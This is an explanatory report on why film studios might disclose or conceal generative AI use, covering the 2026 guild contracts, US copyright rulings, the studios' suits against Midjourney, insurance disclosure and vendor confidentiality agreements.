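A studio must tell the guild if it sells the maker of a public chatbot a licence to use its scripts. It doesn't have to if it uses the same scripts to train a model for its own staff, because it has sold no licence and the public can't use the model. Lionsgate's models, which Runway trained on the studio's own output, would also fall outside the rule if only Lionsgate can use them. The rule also doesn't cover an AI company copying scripts without permission, since there is no licence to report.

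The WGA's summary of the contract describes the notice as covering scripts and "the produced projects based on those scripts", while the memorandum refers only to "literary material". The difference could matter if a studio licensed its finished films but not the screenplays. The memorandum prevails where the two are inconsistent, according to the summary.

### What happens at a confidential briefing

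The WGA can also learn about AI uses that involve no writer. If the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year during the four-year agreement to discuss how the company uses and plans to use generative AI. But the memorandum makes these meetings "subject to appropriate confidentiality agreements".

In a hypothetical case, a studio has used a generative model to turn old scripts into outlines for a sequel. The guild asks for a meeting, its representatives sign a confidentiality agreement, and the studio describes the experiment. The representatives can question it, object to it, and ask whether the sequel's writer will know where the outlines came from. But depending on the agreement's terms, they may not be able to tell other guild members or a reporter. The film then comes out without the public knowing about the use of AI that the studio disclosed to the guild.

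The contract does not automatically make everything at these meetings secret. A confidentiality agreement could cover only the names of unreleased films or the whole conversation. The memorandum also doesn't require a company to bring a list of titles, so a general account of its tools and plans might be enough.

The memorandum also preserves the guild's right under the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, to request information it needs to enforce the AI rules. The guild could use this right to get documents about a particular script, but it would need some reason to ask about that script, and it seldom has one when the use of AI is hidden.

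Confidentiality also has advantages for the guild. Without it, studios would probably say very little about unannounced films to an organisation whose members also work for their competitors. A guild told in confidence about a use of AI can at least prepare for the next negotiation, but its members have to trust officials who may be unable to explain what they know.

Other guilds hold similar talks. The DGA (2023) listed twice-yearly meetings with the studios to "discuss and negotiate over AI" in its summary of that year's deal, and mentioned no confidentiality condition. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 deal has a confidentiality condition for discussions of training licences. The deal also requires producers to notify the union when they sell performances to train a public AI system, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). This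 rule covers pictures and sound, so a studio that sold a finished film as training data could have to notify the actors' union even if the writers' memorandum did not apply.

### Consent and payment for copies of actors

Actors have the strongest right to know about AI, because a producer often needs their consent to use it on them. The rules depend on where a digital replica came from. A producer makes an "employment-based" replica of an actor who is working on the film. Under terms from 2023, the producer generally pays a principal actor for the days the replica's scenes would have taken in person. An "independently created" replica is one that the producer did not make, such as a copy that an actor already owns. The 2023 contract required consent for these replicas but left pay to negotiation. The 2026 contract sets minimum pay at the union's daily rate and adds residuals wherever a human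 performance would have earned them.

Producers can now build a replica of an actor from ordinary footage of the film, without a scan, so the actor might never notice. The new contract also extends the protections for scanned replicas to these "no scan" ones, according to the Association of Talent Agents.

A producer still needs no fresh consent to alter a performance with a replica, as long as the result stays within what the actor performed or recorded, or what the script called for. Suppose an actress playing a woman who refuses a bribe stumbles over a word. The producer could use her replica to correct it. Before the 2026 contract, a producer who later decided that the character should accept the bribe might have written new pages and argued that the altered scene was "scripted". Under the 2026 contract, the word refers only to a script that the actress had received by the last day she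 performed the scene.

The 2023 contract let producers use a replica to dub a performance into another language without the actor's consent. The new contract requires consent, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. A film that starts shooting in June 2027 could therefore reach cinemas in 2028 with its star apparently speaking Spanish, without the studio having needed the star's permission.

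Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan an actor, but they don't automatically have to disclose it. The actor may have to ask for it, which is awkward for somebody who has just got the job.

### The test for synthetic performers

The most contested part of the actors' deal concerns synthetic performers. Producers declared that they do not intend to use one in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to do so must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over it on a strict schedule. The producer must show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with both a digital replica of a real actor and an actor on set.

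A producer might want to use a synthetic performer for a fall that would kill a stuntman. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that the union would then ask why a digital replica of a member could not take the fall. He sees very little difference between what the two kinds of software can do. The member would have to consent to the replica and would get paid.

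If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can take the case to arbitration, in which an independent person decides the dispute. The damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned. If they were capped at that amount, a producer caught secretly using a synthetic performer in a part that would have paid $20,000 would owe only the $20,000 it should have spent anyway. Since the producer might not get caught, cheating would cost less on average than hiring the actor.

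Insiders told TheWrap that the two sides had not agreed on what "significant additional value" means in the test, and the article called the phrase very subjective. A producer could argue that saving $2m on extras paid for a better final battle, and the contract does not settle whether that counts. Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty deters companies because they risk losing in arbitration. He also expects notice, bargaining and arbitration to take roughly a month, which is a problem for a production that has already booked its stages and crew.

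Uncertainty about how arbitrators will rule might deter a cautious studio this year. It will deter studios less once a few cases have been decided, and if arbitrators accept weak reasons in the first ones, producers will learn that they have to prove little. Ivy Kagen Bierman of the law firm Loeb & Loeb sees the arrangement as a way to discuss real cases as they arise and make the rules more concrete in the next contract.

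SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for something simpler, a "Tilly Tax" named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid a fund what it would have paid an actor. Two unnamed studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider the tax, because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. The tax would have been easier to calculate than "value", but a rich studio could have paid it and used synthetic performers anyway.

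The definition also leaves out some characters that viewers might call AI actors. A "synthetic" in the contract must give the clear impression of being a real person, must not resemble an identifiable performer, and must not have a human voice. A generated face with a human actor's voice would not count, so the producer would have no duty under this clause to tell the union about the face. The voice actor would still have the usual rights.

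Screen Daily reported that members approved the contract by 91.4% to 8.6%, but that only 19.3% of them voted. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted for it. The vote is poor evidence that actors in general like the AI terms, because turnout was low and the terms were part of a package with pay and pensions. The low turnout isn't good evidence that they dislike the terms either, since people who are angry about a contract have good reason to vote against it.

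### What directors get to know

Directors will often know more about a film's use of AI than anybody else the guilds represent. Their 2026 deal requires studios to tell them whether and how a project will use AI while still negotiating their employment, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. A director who objects can turn the job down before signing. Studios already had to give feature directors some facts at this stage, including which creative staff they had hired.

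Once a studio has hired a director, it cannot use generative AI for the creative elements of a film without consulting them. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a pair of guides for television directors, applies the same rule to preparation and shooting. Directors also have a right to take part in decisions about costumes, props and effects. The guild sums up its new clause as "footage is footage", meaning that a director has the same authority over a shot whether it came from a camera or a computer.

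Consulting a director is weaker than asking permission, because a studio could hear the director's objections to a generated crowd and still use it. The new control over AI footage would, however, give the director grounds to challenge that decision. Consultation also depends on the studio knowing what its suppliers do. If a designer bases a costume on a generated picture without telling the studio, the studio won't know to consult the director.

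The AMPTP refused to give the directors a share of revenue from public AI models, and insiders told TheWrap that it did not want to bargain over hypothetical licences. Jackson Lewis reports, however, that the directors' deal adds transparency about licences to train commercial models. DGA (2026) announced on 26 June that members had ratified the agreement "overwhelmingly", but gave no figures in its opening statement.

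### Film crews and animators

AI is hardest to trace in costumes, sets and drawings, and the people who make them have weaker rights to information. IATSE, which represents most film crews, agreed its current contract with the studios in 2024. The contract bars employers from making workers supply prompts to an AI system if doing so would displace other workers covered by the agreement. It does not require studios to give audiences, or even the whole crew, a list of the AI tools used on a production.

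The Animation Guild, which is part of IATSE, has a procedure for meeting a studio to discuss the studio's use of AI, but the guild said in 2025 that nobody had used it. Animators may have had little to complain about. Another possible reason is that an artist whose manager has informally asked for AI work would have to turn that request into an official dispute with the manager's employer, and many would rather just do the work.

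The procedure also can't reveal a use of AI that nobody on the union's side has noticed. A storyboard artist can ask for a meeting about a tool they work with, but would have trouble asking for one about pictures that a development executive generated at home and described as reference material.

### Uses that nobody has to report

The disclosure rules in these contracts don't cover a good deal of AI work. When a studio uses a chatbot to judge a script, it gives the writer no AI-generated material, so it owes the writer no notice. It may have no director to tell, because companies often read scripts long before they hire one. The WGA could raise the practice at a twice-yearly meeting, but the studio wouldn't have to say which writers' scripts the chatbot had judged.

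Some uses of AI fall outside the disclosure rules because the studio doesn't know about them, such as when an effects artist at a vendor generates smoke with AI and doesn't say so. American guild contracts also don't usually apply to the many effects artists who work abroad.

Even if the guilds use every right they have, that limits what they can learn about the 300 or so titles in the total Netflix gave its investors. Some are foreign productions, and American writers, actors and directors would normally have no contractual right to information about those.

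A studio can also train a private model on its own library without triggering the new notices about licences. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI in Screenwriting* lists the WGA's right to argue that its contract or other law prohibits training on writers' work. But a guild can't challenge training it doesn't know about, so a studio that expects a challenge has a reason not to disclose the training.

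### Whether studios fear the unions

An unnamed studio executive told New York magazine in 2025 that fear of the unions kept companies quiet about AI. That is plausible, because the 2023 strikes had shut down the industry for 191 days. But it is a convenient explanation for an executive, since it blames the unions for the silence. The executive would also have less direct knowledge of what people feared at other companies.

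Contract talks gave studios a more specific reason to stay silent. The writers' agreement was due to end on 1 May 2026, and the actors' 2023 agreement on 30 June. During the talks, the studios resisted rules on synthetic performers and licensing revenue by arguing that both were still hypothetical. A studio that had publicized a synthetic star in March would have discredited that argument in April. Disclosure could therefore have cost a studio money in the negotiations even if it did not fear a strike.

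However, two of the biggest companies did talk about AI. Netflix discussed using it for the collapsing building in *The Eternaut* in July 2025, less than a year before the contracts ran out. Amazon announced three AI-supported series on 27 May 2026, before the actors had approved their deal or the directors had reached one. If fear of the unions were the main cause of silence, Amazon would probably have waited. Perhaps both companies thought these uses would not affect the talks, since neither announced a synthetic actor in a leading role.

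Crabtree-Ireland has said instead that the studios were being cautious about AI. If he is right, they sometimes announced nothing because they had not used it. His evidence is probably best on actors, who have to consent to most replicas and can complain to the union if something goes wrong. He is less likely to hear about an AI-generated skyline from an effects house in Vancouver. He also negotiated the contracts, so he has some interest in showing that they restrain the studios.

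These explanations can apply to different uses of AI. A studio might avoid synthetic actors out of caution, talk openly about using AI to show a building collapse, and keep quiet about script coverage because assistants and writers would be furious. The executive's remark is most convincing for work that a guild member used to do and might still do if the studio hadn't bought the software.

### Film-makers who might walk away

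A star or director who threatens to leave can stop a film, which a union under contract can rarely do. *Punky Duck* ended as soon as Jorge Gutiérrez withdrew. A studio might therefore worry more about angering one director than about a formal complaint from the DGA.

Some of the most valuable directors are also among the most hostile to generative AI. Guillermo del Toro told NPR in October 2025 that, when asked about using it, he had answered "I'd rather die". Netflix released his *Frankenstein* that autumn, months after it had talked about generative AI in *The Eternaut*. Del Toro did not abandon his film over another production's effects, but he might well have if Netflix had tried to put generated shots in it.

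Christopher Nolan called AI a Trojan Horse, but as president of the DGA he presented members with a contract that allows AI-generated footage under a director's control. The DGA (2026) quoted him in its statement on the deal as saying that one of its three main aims was for members to "remain secure as AI continues to impact our industry". He could distrust AI and still negotiate over its use, especially if he expected studios to use it whatever he said.

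Talent agencies have also looked for ways to control AI. CAA, which represents many of Hollywood's biggest stars, warned in October 2025 that OpenAI's video generator Sora exposed its clients to significant risk. It also runs the CAA Vault, which stores digital scans of clients' faces, bodies and voices so that they can decide who uses them. CAA can consistently object to strangers copying an actor while selling copies on the actor's behalf. Clients with such scans could benefit from the new minimum pay for independently created replicas.

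This gives studios a reason to tell the people they most need, even if they tell nobody else. A star who learns from a trailer that their performance was altered is more dangerous to a production than one who negotiated a fee for the change. Studios have much less reason to tell a freelance illustrator, who can also leave but is easier to replace.

### What changed after the 2026 settlements

The settlements removed one motive for silence, at least for a while, because all three contracts last four years. Studios no longer have to worry that an announcement about AI in the next few months will make a deal with one of the guilds more expensive. Studios also know more about what the guilds will accept. A producer who gets an actor's consent for a replica and pays the agreed rate can now answer critics by pointing to a contract that the actor's union approved.

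A producer who hides a synthetic performer now risks damages beyond an actor's pay. That should discourage producers from breaking the rules, but it may also give any who do a stronger motive to stay silent, because admitting it afterwards would be expensive.

Netflix announced its 300 titles on 16 July, 20 days after the directors ratified the last of the three deals. The timing would fit studios waiting to settle with the guilds, but mid-July is also when Netflix normally publishes its quarterly letter. A better test would be whether companies that had said little before, such as Disney, start naming films now that the talks are over.

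Guild members still worry about AI. Crabtree-Ireland said that actors felt more secure than in 2023 but still had "a very, very strong concern about AI", according to Newswav's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*. He pointed out how much the tools had improved in three years. A contract can reassure actors about consent and pay, but they may still doubt that there will be as many parts in 2030.

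The next negotiations are also closer than the four-year deals suggest, because the current IATSE and Animation Guild contracts expire on 31 July 2027. Those unions represent the illustrators, storyboard artists and editors whose work AI already affects, so studios can't plausibly call the effect hypothetical. A studio that expects to bargain with them next summer still has a reason to say little about how much paid drawing work it has replaced with AI.

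## Does copyright law give studios a reason to hide AI use?

Copyright could give a studio three reasons to keep quiet about AI, even if no guild objected. An artist who learns that an AI model made a shot might sue for infringement. A competitor might find out which parts of a film aren't protected by copyright. And an AI company that the studio is suing might point out that the studio uses similar tools.

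### How an announcement could help someone sue

A developer may copy millions of pictures to train an AI model, but a film-maker who rents the model makes none of those copies. A film does not infringe copyright merely because the AI model used to make it was trained on unlicensed work. The owner of a picture would have to show that the film copied something protected from that picture. But a film-maker can infringe without meaning to. According to *AI Copyright Showdown*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, recognisable output could create liability even if courts decide that the training was legal.

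A copyright claimant with no direct evidence of copying usually has to show that the film-makers had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. An artist who paints the same thing independently does not infringe. Suppose a photographer sees a film with a ruined lighthouse that looks very like the one in her photograph. The studio should win if an effects artist painted the lighthouse without ever seeing her work. But if a model generated it, showing that the artist never saw her work isn't enough, because her photograph may have been in the training data. If the studio announced which shot was generated and which model it used, her lawyers would know what to ask and whom to ask.

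Disclosure would matter mainly in doubtful cases. The owner of a famous character would recognise a copy without an announcement, and once someone sues, a court can order the studio to reveal how it made the shot. So silence protects studios mostly from people who would never sue without disclosure. Netflix's total of about 300 titles would barely help the photographer, since it doesn't identify a shot or a model.

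A studio that hides copied material in a film could be sued over it a decade later. Copyright owners have three years to sue, but many courts start counting only when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner who sues in time can recover damages however old the infringement is.

### What American courts have decided about training

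Studios that train models on other people's work face the same legal question as AI companies about whether the training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*).

Two judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, but with large reservations. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, which LexisNexis described as the largest known copyright payout in American history. The same week as Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, who had produced no evidence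 of harm to their market (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). In slides from July, the law professor Jorge Contreras attributed that result to poor lawyering and noted that the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use (Contreras, 2026).

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on the question. It found that the AI company Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database (Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The judges considered the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

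Madigan (2026), who wrote for a group that represents copyright owners, states his view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own a statement of an idea that can be stated in very few ways. The case is not a close match for film, because Ross's tool found existing court decisions and did not write new ones. However, its reasoning about competition could count against a video generator that was trained on effects footage and now replaces effects work. The ruling binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California, where the studios are suing.

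In New York, newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI in a bigger test of the law. Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in an October brief that AI companies can already buy training licences, so unlicensed training deprives copyright owners of sales. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from CCIA, a technology industry group, argues that training is fair use and calls the dispute the most important opportunity so far to resolve the issue. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the law as unsettled on 5 November.

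A studio's lawyers therefore can't promise that a popular generator is legal. In July the car photography company Evox sued several AI companies over at least 100,000 photographs, including Runway, whose software film-makers use (Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*). If Evox won, a film with Runway-generated traffic would not automatically infringe, because Evox owns its photographs, not the appearance of the cars in them. But a court could restrict the tool while a production was still using it. That risk gives studios a good reason to choose tools carefully, but hiding their choice from audiences would not reduce it.

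### Footage that nobody owns

In the United States, copyright protects only what a person creates. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged this rule by applying to register a picture and listing his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thaler had said the machine made the picture on its own, so the court did not have to decide how much a person who uses AI must contribute to get a copyright.

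The United States Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that typing prompts into the tools then available does not give a person enough control to count as the author of the output. Someone who asks for a lighthouse collapsing in a storm supplies the idea but does not control details such as where the waves break. People can still hold copyright in a drawing of their own that remains visible in the output, in changes they make afterwards, and in a creative selection or arrangement of generated material.

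The US Copyright Office refused to register the AI-generated part of Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, although he had entered at least 624 prompts. Allen sued over the refusal. In early 2025, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had selected and combined many AI-generated fragments. That registration covers the selection and arrangement of the fragments, but not the fragments.

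In the report's film example, generated effects or background art do not prevent copyright from protecting the film as a whole, even if nobody owns the effects separately.

### Ninety generated seconds in a two-hour film

Suppose a studio releases a two-hour film in which a storm destroys a lighthouse. A crew filmed everything except the storm, which lasts 90 seconds, or 1.25% of the running time. A model generated the storm's 15 shots, mostly from text prompts. For one shot, an artist also gave the model a drawing of a ship. An editor chose the 15 shots from 200 attempts.

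| Part of the film | Who made it | Does copyright protect it? | What could a rival copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other 118.5 minutes | The cast and crew | Yes | Nothing substantial without permission or fair use |
| One storm shot, without sound | A model, from text | Probably not | The whole shot |
| The choice and order of the 15 shots | The editor | Yes, if it is creative enough | Single shots, or a different arrangement |
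| Music and dialogue | A composer, a writer and actors | Yes | Neither |
| The storm scene in the script | The screenwriter | Yes, as written | The idea of a storm destroying a lighthouse |
| The ship | A model, from the artist's drawing | Yes, where the drawing is still visible | The waves around it |

The studio has little to lose by announcing that it used AI in the storm sequence. To use one of the shots safely, a rival would need to know that a model had generated it and that no artist had changed it much, and an announcement would supply only part of that information. A rival that guessed wrong could owe up to $150,000 in statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss, so it would be easier to generate another storm.

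A studio could lose far more if a model had designed a character, because characters earn money from toys, games and sequels, sometimes for decades. The studio would still own its footage of an actor in the costume, but it might have trouble stopping another company from selling a doll based on the generated design. If the studio publicly credited the design to a model, toy makers would have a reason to test the studio's rights to it.

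AI use in character design is also easy to hide. Hiding it could discourage copying for a while, but it wouldn't give the studio rights it doesn't have. If the studio sued a toy maker, the toy maker's lawyers could question the studio under oath about who designed the character.

### What the registration form reveals

Copyright begins as soon as somebody records a film, but the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing. Prompt registration also allows the owner to claim statutory damages and legal fees. Under guidance from March 2023, applicants must disclose AI-generated material that is more than minimal and exclude it from their claim. An official said at a Copyright Office webinar that year that material is more than minimal if it would qualify for copyright had a person made it, so the studio would have to exclude the storm, even though it is only 1.25% of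 the film.

The studio would claim the rest of the film and enter something like "90-second storm sequence generated by artificial intelligence" as excluded material. It would not have to name the model. So if the photographer with the lighthouse picture found the record, she would learn that AI made the storm, but not which company's training data to ask about.

Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact on a copyright registration application is a crime, but the maximum fine of $2,500 would do little to deter a studio. Losing the registration would cost more. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knew the application contained an error and the Copyright Office would have refused it if it had known about the error. The studio could register again, but it might lose statutory damages for copying that began before the new registration, such as piracy in the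 film's opening month.

In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court decided that honest mistakes of fact or law do not invalidate a copyright registration. A studio that doesn't know about a vendor's AI use therefore has a safer registration than one that knows and says nothing. This gives studios some reason to follow the "don't ask, don't tell" approach that Peter Woodbridge described to The Economist. But the Court added that deliberately avoiding the facts can be evidence of knowledge, and a studio's ignorance doesn't make it the owner of generated footage.

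Anyone can search copyright registrations in the Copyright Office's online catalogue. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that contain AI-generated material. A studio can therefore tell the Office that a model made 90 seconds of a film and never mention it in the publicity. The disclosure would be public, but very few people check a film's registration before buying a ticket.

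Journalists could use the catalogue to look for AI use in films. They could start with productions whose makers have already talked about AI footage, such as *The American Experiment* and *Young Washington*, see how the registrations describe it, then search for similar wording in other films' records. They would find only some of the AI use, because a registration may not mention AI if there was very little of it, if people reworked the output heavily, or if the applicant didn't know about it.

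### The studios' cases against AI companies

Disney and Universal sued the image generator company Midjourney in June 2025, saying it had trained on their work and produced copies of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in September, and a judge combined the cases that November (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers’ suit v. Midjourney* (2025)). The three studios also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo service generates video, in September 2025 over similar copying.

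The court has not decided the question of fair use in the Midjourney case. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes, approved a plan for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the pictures and videos it used to train five generations of its image model and its video model. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reported in October that the main judge, John Kronstadt, had yet to rule on Midjourney's attempt to remove the claim of contributory infringement, which means helping other people infringe.

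Midjourney bases that attempt on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The studios' claim treats subscribers who ask Midjourney for Darth Vader as infringers. By the same logic, a studio employee would infringe if a prompt produced somebody else's character and the employee used the result in a film.

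The studios have also acted against AI companies without suing. In February 2026, a realistic video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread online. Its maker had used Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The Economist reported that Disney, Paramount, the Motion Picture Association and others sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop its alleged infringement. ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and added safeguards. Sending a letter is much cheaper than suing, and the sender doesn't have to hand over documents about its own AI use.

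These lawsuits are compatible with some uses of AI. Disney agreed in December 2025 to license its characters to OpenAI's video generator Sora. After Sora closed and the deal fell apart, Disney said it would still work with AI that respects "IP and the rights of creators", according to Gizmodo's *Midjourney Thinks Hollywood Should Fess Up About Using AI*. Disney can consistently sell licences and sue companies that don't buy them, but it would be inconsistent to train its own model on other people's pictures without permission while suing Midjourney for doing that.

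Midjourney's August 2025 reply to Disney's lawsuit stated that "many dozens" of its subscribers had email addresses linked to Disney and Universal, and that effects companies working for the studios often used it, according to updown.ru's *Midjourney Slams Lawsuit Filed by Disney to Prevent AI Training*. Midjourney can check its own customer list, so the number is probably accurate. But it is small compared with Disney's workforce alone, which exceeds 200,000 people, and an email address doesn't show whether its owner used Midjourney for film work, for personal projects or to collect evidence for the lawsuit.

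### Whether a studio's own AI use would help Midjourney in court

Midjourney could use evidence about the studios' AI to support two main legal arguments. The first is based on industry custom. Midjourney's lawyer, Bobby Ghajar, argued that if the studios train image models on unlicensed work, even just for storyboards and ideas, this would show that the film industry treats such training as normal (Videomaker's *Midjourney says studios train their own AI on copyrighted work*). The second is "unclean hands", a rule that lets a court refuse to help a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter.

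The magistrate judge, Joel Richlin, mostly rejected these arguments on 15 June 2026, when he ruled on Midjourney's request for the studios' documents. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet summarised his reasons on her blog (Tushnet (2026), *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). He reasoned that fair use depends on what Midjourney did with the studios' work, not on what the studios did with AI. Courts regularly reject "everybody else is doing it" as a defence to infringement. The unclean hands defence also rarely succeeds, and it requires the defendant to show that the misconduct injured it personally.

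Tushnet doubted part of Richlin's argument, which relied on the principle that copying can be fair for one purpose but not for another. She asked whether a studio training a similar model would just be a different user with the same purpose as Midjourney. If so, the studio would have trouble arguing that its own training was legal but Midjourney's was not.

Richlin ordered the studios to produce some documents about generative AI, including evidence that they approved its use in pictures or videos meant for consumers and featuring the characters in the case. He decided that records of tools the studios use only internally were irrelevant or not worth the trouble of producing. A studio could therefore withhold records of using AI to plan a *Star Wars* scene, but would have to tell Midjourney's lawyers if it had approved an AI-generated Darth Vader for the finished film. The public might still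 not find out, because courts often let companies mark such documents confidential.

Midjourney asked Kronstadt to overrule parts of the order, and at a hearing on 17 August he questioned its limits. According to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026), he suggested that the studios' use of copyrighted works could be relevant to licensing markets. The studios can argue that Midjourney's copying deprives them of licence fees. If they also trained models on other people's work without paying, Midjourney could argue that hardly anyone in the industry pays such fees. Evidence that they had paid for their training data would help the studios.

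The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called Midjourney's requests a "fishing expedition". Companies routinely oppose broad requests for internal documents because producing them is expensive and can expose business plans, so the studios' resistance is not evidence that they have been training on unlicensed work. As Shumaker pointed out, the order does not establish that Disney or Universal did anything wrong.

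But a plaintiff has good reason not to publish what it has just persuaded a judge to keep private. If Disney announced that it had trained a storyboard tool on pictures from the internet, Midjourney could quote the announcement in its next filing, even if the judge gave it little weight. Staying silent wouldn't hide everything, because Midjourney's terms make prompts and pictures public by default, and Richlin observed that the company is free to search its own records for what the studios' employees have made.

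### Licensed models and promises to pay

Studios can respond to these risks by using a model whose makers say they had permission to use its training data. The best-known example in Hollywood is Marey, a video model from Moonvalley, which works with Natasha Lyonne's studio, Asteria. Moonvalley says it trained Marey only on licensed material. A studio that uses such a model can sue Midjourney without obvious hypocrisy, and people whose work was not in the training data are less likely to have a claim.

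Outsiders can rarely check what a company means when it calls an AI model's training data "licensed". Adobe promoted its Firefly image generator as a commercially safe alternative to competitors, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training pictures were AI-generated, some by Midjourney. Adobe's stock library terms allowed it to use those pictures, but Midjourney's model had been trained on the work of artists who never dealt with Adobe.

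Training a model on licensed material also doesn't solve the ownership problem. If the studio in the example had generated its storm with Marey from text prompts, copyright would still probably not protect the shots. Marey also lets film-makers guide the result with their own footage and sketches, which could leave more human work visible in it and so strengthen the studio's claim to the footage. But this would help just as much with an unlicensed model.

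Some AI companies offer customers an indemnity, a promise to pay if somebody sues them. In 2023 Google promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over both its training data and their output. Such promises usually exclude customers who switch off the safety filters or try to infringe. They may also exclude output that the customer has altered, which is a problem in film because compositors alter almost everything. Midjourney, by contrast, warns users in its terms that it will try to recover any money it loses because they knowingly infringed.

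An indemnity also protects a studio only if the company that gave it can pay. Google could pay a very large judgment, but a start-up might go bankrupt if a hundred customers made claims at once. And no indemnity gives a studio ownership of footage that copyright doesn't protect.

### What a production has to tell its insurer

Distributors usually won't release a film without errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims of copying, defamation and invasion of privacy. Insurers have long asked whether a lawyer has checked the script and whether the producer has permission to use the music. They now also tend to ask which generative AI tools the production used, what it made with them, whether the tools' terms allow commercial use and how much people changed the output. Depending on the answers, an insurer might charge more, exclude the AI material from coverage or ask the producer to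 replace it.

A producer has a strong incentive to answer the insurer's questions about AI truthfully. Suppose a film is insured for $1m per claim and the producer conceals that a model generated the lighthouse. If the photographer's lawsuit costs $600,000, the insurer could refuse to pay and try to cancel the policy. If it succeeded, the film would be uninsured against every other claim too.

Not knowing about AI use is riskier for a producer's insurance than for a copyright registration. Under California's insurance code, even unintentional concealment of an important fact can allow an insurer to cancel a policy, though some policies limit this right. If a freelancer secretly generates a background with AI, a producer who honestly reports no AI use may keep the registration valid but still put the insurance at risk. An insured production therefore has a good reason to ask its vendors about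 AI, whatever it decides to tell the public.

### Which risk justifies silence

Concerns about infringement and ownership mainly give studios reasons to choose tools carefully, keep records and tell the Copyright Office and the insurer the truth. Naming the exact model behind a shot could help someone claiming infringement, so a studio might reasonably leave that detail out of its publicity, but this would not explain hiding the use of AI altogether. The main exception is a generated character design, because the studio could lose valuable merchandise sales if competitors learned how weak its rights were.

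The Midjourney lawsuit gives Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. a stronger reason to say nothing about their own AI use, especially about models they may have trained themselves. Netflix and Amazon, which have talked more openly about AI, are not suing Midjourney. This is only weak evidence that the lawsuit encourages silence, because both companies also began as technology businesses and depend less on cinema tickets, which could explain their openness. The end of the case will provide a better test. If the three studios start describing their AI tools soon afterwards, the lawsuit was probably one reason for their silence.

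## How do contracts with vendors and AI companies keep use confidential?

Artists and vendors often know the most about how a film used AI, but their contracts usually forbid them to talk about it. These contracts cover almost everything about a production, so an artist may be silent about AI only because they can't discuss any of their work.

### From the artist to the public

Netflix tells people who work on its shows that all information about a show is confidential, including everything they contribute to it. If a freelance artist added smoke to a shot, the smoke would be confidential whether the artist generated it with AI, painted it or filmed it. Netflix's stated reasons, that leaks hurt the team and can weaken a show's launch, have nothing to do with AI.

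Keywords Studios' *FAQ regarding Netflix NDA*, written for freelance subtitlers, allows them to say publicly that they work for the vendor, but not that Netflix is the vendor's client unless Netflix has given the vendor written permission. They may list a series on their CVs only after it has come out and the vendor has agreed. They may not ask an online forum how to translate a line of dialogue. They must keep information confidential for two years after receiving it.

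An effects artist's contract may have different terms, but a request to discuss the work would probably take a similar route. The artist would ask the vendor, and the vendor would ask Netflix, perhaps through the production company, which usually can't publicize such details without the streamer's agreement either. Netflix could describe the smoke whenever it liked. An artist who had secretly used AI couldn't ask permission to talk about it without admitting it to the vendor.

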